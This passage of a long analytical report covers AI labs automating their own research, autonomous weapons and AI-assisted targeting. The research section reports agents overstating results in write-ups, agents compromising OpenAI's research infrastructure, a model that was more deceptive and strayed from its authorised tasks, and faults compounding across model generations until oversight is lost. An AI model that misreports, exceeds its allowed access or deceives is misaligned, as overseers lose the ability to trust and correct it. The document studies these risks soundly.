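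Kavukcuoglu's remark came only weeks later and is hard to reconcile with that report, though practice may have changed in the meantime. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) describes agents that control an undisclosed share of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. In the same account, Kavukcuoglu insists that full recursive self-improvement is still far away. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the interview offered an executive's impression of his own lab. But Google also had some reason to find no acceleration, because the opposite finding in a safety report could have led to demands for stronger safeguards.

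Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR then got much closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the researchers who saw that evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

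### Where the agents do well and where they fail

AI is best at research when somebody has already defined success. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which the model must make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

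Claude agents also did well on the AI safety problem of getting good results from a strong model when only a weaker one supervises it. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

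Without such a target, the agents do much worse. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method. Such a test is hard to repeat because once a method is public, later models are likely to be trained on descriptions of it.

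In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This is a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to please, though they knew the subject better than any other judge. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test are perhaps more worrying for people who supervise this work, because a manager who read only the summaries would have thought the research was going well.

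Anthropic also tested models' judgement directly. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a wrong direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always deferred to the model would therefore avoid some mistakes but probably also discard many sound decisions.

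### What people still check

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is decent evidence that somebody was following those tasks, but not that anybody read all the code.

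If a team of engineers produces eight times as much code, checking every line with the same care takes eight times as long. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it goes into the company's codebase, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers wrote that code, so the reviewer may do worse on code written by Claude, which could share its blind spots.

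In an internal discussion, one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks, adding, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one remark, but it is a first-hand account of losing oversight. The employee still had full power to stop the work but no longer knew what was being done.

Checking becomes more important as models take on more of their successors' training. A model with a slight tendency to overstate its results could pass that tendency on to the next model, which would then help review the training of the one after. Anthropic acknowledges that rare faults in today's models might compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Nobody has shown this happening across generations of real models, and a careful reviewer might catch the fault early. If it did happen, people would face the problem of judgement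 that Wiener saw in the checkers program, and the machine would also be helping to judge itself.

### Whether the companies can stop

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed that it could interrupt its own training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, while other research continued.

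On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted work on a model called Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. Total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, but it did little to slow the company's research overall.

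OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company can stop, because it meant giving up a product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

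The delay was short, however, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Deciding not to sell a model also leaves open whether staff may use it for research, and recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case is weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

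Several people who know these companies well doubt that they would stop. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

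Two resignations from large companies do not show what most employees think, and the people who leave are likely to be the most worried. But Robinson's job was to explain OpenAI's safety work to the public, so his loss of confidence counts for more than an outsider's. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff at all the leading developers to resign too. Resignations may put pressure on a company, but they also remove the people most likely to argue for shelving the next model.

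Some people at AI companies want somebody else to impose limits. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that pausing alone would mainly change which company is ahead. The condition is hard to meet because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and any developer that cheated could take the lead. Anthropic would therefore be free to continue until somebody solved the verification problem, which it has promised to work on.

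### A fast course or a slow one

Experts disagree about how much this matters. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes some observers who expect fully automated research and a rapid rise in AI's abilities, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The case for a fast course begins with the length of the software tasks that models can complete. According to Anthropic, this has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, and grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. Models succeed at tasks of this length half the time, so a person still has to find the failures. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from trying something at a larger scale, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work that models now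 do well. Research judgement might then be another skill that AI lacks for a while and later acquires. If so, p would approach 1, and progress could accelerate just when people were used to its being gradual. Christiano's and Burnham's warnings make most sense on this view.

People who expect slower progress argue that the need for judgement, limited computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas will keep holding research back. Faster programming, for example, cannot make a chip factory finish sooner. The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI still lacks the part of research that matters most, and Google's index has stayed steady, with no sign yet of a runaway process. Sceptics also distrust those making the claims. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train",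 and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no real cause for concern and expected AI simply to keep progressing.

The slow view fits the evidence up to late 2026 better. AI has made many tasks inside the companies much quicker, but nobody has published good evidence of runaway acceleration in the whole process. This is only limited reassurance, because the formula predicts modest gains until very little human work is left. Even if progress stays slow, people could lose track of the work if companies keep cutting the review that slows them down.

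If recursive self-improvement is happening fast, models should improve more quickly than the growth in computing power can explain. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, which would help outsiders notice such a change. For now, a company can redact the most informative evidence, and the public might learn of the change only from the models themselves.

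## Weapons that fire without waiting for a person

Armies and navies let machines make fast decisions long before AI companies did. They began with missile defence, because a missile may kill a crew that waits too long for approval to fire.

### Why missile defence came first

In early 2024 US warships were protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea from Yemen's Houthi militia. The Palestine Chronicle quotes Vice Admiral Brad Cooper telling CBS that a missile hit about 75 seconds after launch, and that a destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. By then four US warships had shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, so people can make such decisions when missiles arrive one at a time. But if ten missiles arrived together and a captain needed 12 seconds for each, judging them in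 turn would take 120 seconds, longer than the 75 seconds between launch and impact.

Defence is also easier to automate than attack. In *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (Scientific American, 2020), the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, does not count Israel's Iron Dome or the Phalanx gun on US warships as fully autonomous, because they defend one place, do not aim at people and start only when a person switches them on in an emergency.

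The Patriot, which the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and a country under nuclear attack will accept a lot of risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners, and the Army at first told crews not to use its automatic mode.

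That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for a person to manage each step of the defence. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the Army was too pleased with the results. It relied more on the automatic mode while giving crews less training and experience.

Automated weapons can also cause deaths by failing to fire. In the same war, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers. The battery's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. After about 100 hours the error was a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, reports that specialists had already written a patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run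 the computer for so long without restarting it.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles, and its screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

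The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to respond to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the programmed description of an anti-radiation missile covered so many types from around the world that a descending Tornado fitted it. The British inquiry thought the description should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

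The identification signal should have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado did not send the encrypted reply because its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of which aircraft were flying where.

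A person did approve this shot, but nearly all the evidence came from the system that had made the mistake. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and this crew had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The inquiry thought the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it if the crew had waited.

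US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's faulty equipment. It found that the crew that shot the jet down had acted in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The longer British list of causes is more convincing, because one broken device should not be enough to get a friendly aircraft shot down.

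### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any missile launched. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" by interfering with one another when they were close together and tracking the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a shot, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. Near where the target should have been, the missile switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

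The standby rule had put a person back in the loop, but he used a single control to both prepare a launcher and authorise it to fire. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

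The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made friendly aircraft safer, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to ask permission first. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the fight, but luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the board found that the friend-or-foe system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

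The board also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. With about 60 batteries, radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, and the system mistook one in 100,000 for a missile, it would have produced 20 false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so about two in three alarms would have been false. In a war with 500 enemy missiles and only 20,000 observations of friendly aircraft, the same system would produce about one false alarm for every 2,500 real ones. Operators would be right to trust its alarms in that war, but not in the one they fought.

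The board proposed giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better, because they had so little time and information to overrule the system. It traces the root cause to the buying process years earlier, in which operators were consulted only when the design was too expensive to change. Testers had found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in training.

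Hawley accepts much of both arguments. In a 1992 paper, he warned about the use of automation in air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. When a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

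The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors kept occurring in tests. But he supports automation against massed missile attacks, when a crew that trusts the machine too little could also get people killed.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming has been the main reason for giving drones more autonomy in Ukraine. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video sent by radio. An enemy transmitter can drown out the signal, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends, so the pilot often loses control in the last few hundred metres.

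Terminal guidance deals with this by letting the drone complete the attack. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then compares each video frame with the one before and steers to keep the target in the centre, even if the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of about seven. The gain is probably smaller in bad conditions, since simple software can lose a target behind smoke or trees. The technology was soon in wide use. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under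 a Pentagon contract.

Both armies have also connected drones to their pilots with many kilometres of optical fibre, which nobody can jam. A cable doesn't speed up the pilot's decisions, so its popularity is good evidence that the armies' main problem was the lost connection. Autonomy was therefore not the only solution, though a cable can snag or break and limits the drone's range.

Ukraine's security service used autonomy as a backup on 1 June 2025, when it attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries. The service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads detonated automatically on reaching their targets. People had selected the target aircraft long before, but nobody could have called off those drones if something had changed.

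Drone swarms were still small in September 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, usually with three drones. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated with each other to set when each would drop its bombs. The main benefit was that fewer soldiers could fly more drones.

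Russia may have gone further. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine is an imperfect source on its enemy's weapons, and the components it found indicate what the drone might be able to do but don't establish how often it chose a target without a person.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people is similarly uncertain. In March 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that, during fighting in Libya the year before, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Turkish Kargu-2, had "hunted down" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

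Many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had killed people on its own initiative, which the panel had not claimed. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had been in autonomous mode during an attack, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, but its chief executive said after the report that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Both the company and the newspapers had an interest in how they described the drone, and the published evidence does not settle the matter.

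Israel's Harpy drone is a less disputed example of a weapon that finds its own targets. It circles over an area searching for radar signals, determines whether a signal is hostile and dives at the source. It targets equipment, but the crew operating a radar is usually close by.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US rule on such weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets after activation without further input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). By these definitions, a Patriot in automatic mode is autonomous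 even with a crew watching it. A Ukrainian drone that follows a tank is semi-autonomous because its pilot marked the target, even when nobody can recall the drone.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both kinds but does not define the phrase. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left it unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. Sharkey warns that it could mean no human control if somebody considered that appropriate. US officials have replied that the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. This is true, since a ship's gun may have seconds to fire while a bomber crew has hours to plan, but such a flexible rule is hard to break. Air defence has long had a similar requirement for "positive human control", and Hawley found that officials would accept little more than "a warm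 body at the system's control station" as meeting it.

The directive's firmer provisions require weapons to perform reliably under realistic conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary. They also require senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempt supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks.

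President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. The memorandum also ordered a yearly review, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter about the update, Senator Gallego asked how the new version would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and of software that only recommends targets (Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*). He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

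Some senators tried to put the rules into law, where the Pentagon could not change them by itself. Their defence bill would require human judgement and make the Pentagon report incidents and safety tests to Congress. But NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve, so it would make the directive's vague rules harder to repeal without clarifying them.

### Anthropic's refusal

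The most public fight over these rules was a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

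Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for defence. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should set the limit than about today's weapons. The Pentagon has the better argument on legitimacy, since it answers to an elected government. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit because no US law bans autonomous weapons and the main restriction is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. The order to rewrite that policy came about three months after the dispute.

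### The new command

On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the US military. He said the war in Ukraine had shown that armies need a system built to adapt quickly, not one particular type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). The command does not yet exist. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January for proposing a commander to Trump and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

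Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mainly to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange". That appeals to the Pentagon because the Navy sometimes fired missiles costing as much as $4 million in the Red Sea at drones that could cost about $10,000. Cheap drones don't have to be autonomous, but an army that wants to use thousands at once will struggle to find a pilot for each.

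### The talks at the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so a single country can block them. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulating the rest. When Sharkey wrote in 2020, the United States, Russia, Israel and Australia were leading the resistance to a treaty, and the United States and Russia objected even to the term "human control".

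In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, backed further work towards an agreement on such weapons by 156 votes to 5. The US and Russia voted against. The resolution is not binding. A treaty without the countries that build the most advanced weapons would have limited effect, though it might make those weapons harder to sell or use openly.

In 2023, Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The experts in Geneva were due to report to a conference in November 2026, but on 24 November he was still asking the Security Council for negotiations. His deadline will almost certainly pass without a treaty.

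### Fewer errors, or a supervisor in name only

Machines do not tire or panic, and a drone that keeps its aim after losing contact is less likely to hit something its pilot did not choose. An unmanned system can also wait before firing because it has no crew to protect. The Patriot crew fired at the Tornado partly because they thought they were about to be hit, but a commander might risk losing an unmanned battery while checking what was coming.

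Critics often point out that people are still to blame for many accidents with automated systems. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says that automation reduces the total number of errors, but people cause a larger share of those that remain. If accidents fall from 100 to 20 and those caused by human error fall from 50 to 15, the human share rises from half to three-quarters even though people are safer overall.

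An article in The Forge, an Australian military journal, replies that the severity of errors and the number that go unnoticed matter more than the error rate. A fault in shared software can appear in every battery on the same night, whereas a tired gunner makes one mistake at a time. This argument is strongest when the machine is new and nobody knows its faults. Once engineers find a fault, they can remove it from every copy, which is harder with a bad habit shared by thousands of soldiers.

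The case against relying on a supervisor with only seconds to act is stronger. Sharkey argues that people who have less than a minute to think tend to overlook contradictory evidence and suppress their doubts. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which was not enough because they had no independent way to check what the screen showed. A working link to headquarters might have saved the aircraft, even if using it had left the crew less time to think. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had the authority to decide but did not understand what his order would do.

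People can exercise real supervision under such pressure if they make the important decisions beforehand. They can set aside protected routes for returning friendly aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended, narrow the target description to match what the enemy has, and turn on the automatic mode only during an attack. This works fairly well for a ship defending itself in open sea, where almost anything approaching at several times the speed of sound is a missile. It works much less well for a drone searching a town for military lorries, because instructions given an hour earlier cannot specify who will be in each lorry it finds.

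## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but an army attacking a building can usually choose when to strike and spend days checking that it is a legitimate target. Software has cut that time sharply. Israel's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

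Both are decision-support systems, which gather information and recommend targets for people to approve but do not fire weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons therefore does not cover Maven. The fear is that people approve far more targets than they can judge.

### From data to a list of targets

A decision-support system links material about the same person or place, such as phone records, satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, compares it with a description of a target, and produces a list of possible targets. Staff are then supposed to check each entry, estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, choose a weapon and pass the target to a commander for approval. After the attack, analysts assess the damage and should use their findings to correct the data for next time.

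People can approve every strike on such a list without having found any of the targets. Suppose an army used to consider 100 targets a week, two of them mistakes, and careful reviewers caught one of the two. Software now generates 1,000 targets a week with the same error rate, so 20 are mistakes, and the hurried reviewers catch only two. The army now attacks 18 wrong targets a week instead of one.

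### How Lavender scored people

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

According to these officers, the army gave Lavender information about people it already believed belonged to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender learned which characteristics they shared, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples including belonging to a chat group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, though many people with no connection to Hamas also change phones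 during a war.

Somebody has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90 and 5% of them are not militants, while 30,000 score above 80 and 15% of them are not. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 triples the list but raises the number of wrongly marked people from 500 to 4,500. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets changed all the time, depending on where the army set the threshold. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

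About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved general use of the lists. The mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The number could be higher, because a name counted as correct if the person was linked to an armed group, even if he did not fight for it.

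### Twenty seconds for each person

One officer usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings had no women. That check could catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman. At that pace, an officer working without a break would approve 180 names an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong at the reported error rate. The officer said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. Another source said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about the individual, because the machine was statistically right often enough.

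The Conversation describes two other systems that helped the military decide where and when to strike. Habsora proposes buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the military when somebody on Lavender's list came home, often to his family. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. An error in the list could therefore lead the army to kill a household in which nobody was a militant.

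At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Fifty officers spending ten minutes on each name would have needed about three weeks. People with the right language skills and access to the intelligence may have been scarce, but on these figures the army could probably have spent much longer on each name if it had wanted to.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. In the reply Abraham printed, it described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts" and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians. It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was entitled to attack.

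The rule and the officers' account could both be accurate if some officers spent only 20 seconds on the independent examination. The denial of prediction is harder to reconcile with a score for how likely somebody is to be a militant. No outsider has inspected Lavender or its records, but the officers described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, which makes them more believable. Their testimony is good evidence of how some staff worked in the first weeks of the war, but weaker evidence for exact figures such as the 10%.

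### How a building gets into Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video, and it has since become a general system for intelligence and command. More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and that it supported almost all of roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

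Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. It has probably improved since. However, human analysts, rather than Maven's object recognition, usually put buildings such as barracks on the target list. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former senior defence official who explained that specialised analysts designate buildings years in advance, with layers of oversight, in databases kept on Maven. An entry may then go unreviewed until a commander considers striking the building.

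Intelligence officers are expected to check old data against newer imagery, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Delaying this check saves work in peacetime, since most buildings on the list never become targets. But it means staff do the most important check just before an attack, when they have the least time.

### A thousand targets in a day

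The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

There are 1,440 minutes in a day. If a single team had reviewed 1,000 targets one after another during those 24 hours, it would have had

1,440 ÷ 1,000 = 1.44 minutes, or about 86 seconds, for each.

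The figure of 86 seconds per target is a lower bound on the time available because several teams can work at once. With 20 teams, each would have had 50 targets and almost 29 minutes for each one. Staff could also have reviewed many targets before the war began. The figure is therefore not an estimate of actual review time, unlike the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, which came from somebody who reviewed targets.

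Other evidence suggests that the reviews were short. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. After an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February, staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small".

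### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, compiled testimony from survivors and parents. The school had just announced that it was closing because of news of the war, and many parents had 30 minutes or less to collect their children. After the first missile, staff moved some pupils to the prayer room, and the second missile hit that area too.

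Reported death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) used an early figure from the Iranian authorities. A later count came from a UN mission, which found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in early reports | 168 people, or in some versions 168 children and 14 adults |
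| Iranian authorities, quoted by Human Rights Watch in March | At least 175 |
| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a foetus |
| Airwars, in October | At least 157, including 123 children |
| UN mission | 157 |

If 168 was originally the total, the versions that add 14 adults to it count some people twice. That double counting may also explain the figure of about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Airwars's count is the most reliable, because its researchers identified all 157 people by name and looked for independent sources to confirm the prosecutor's list. All the children were 13 or younger.

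### Old intelligence and ignored warnings

The school's building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which was apparently the intended target. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. US databases still listed the site as military more than eight years later. According to Erfan, one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

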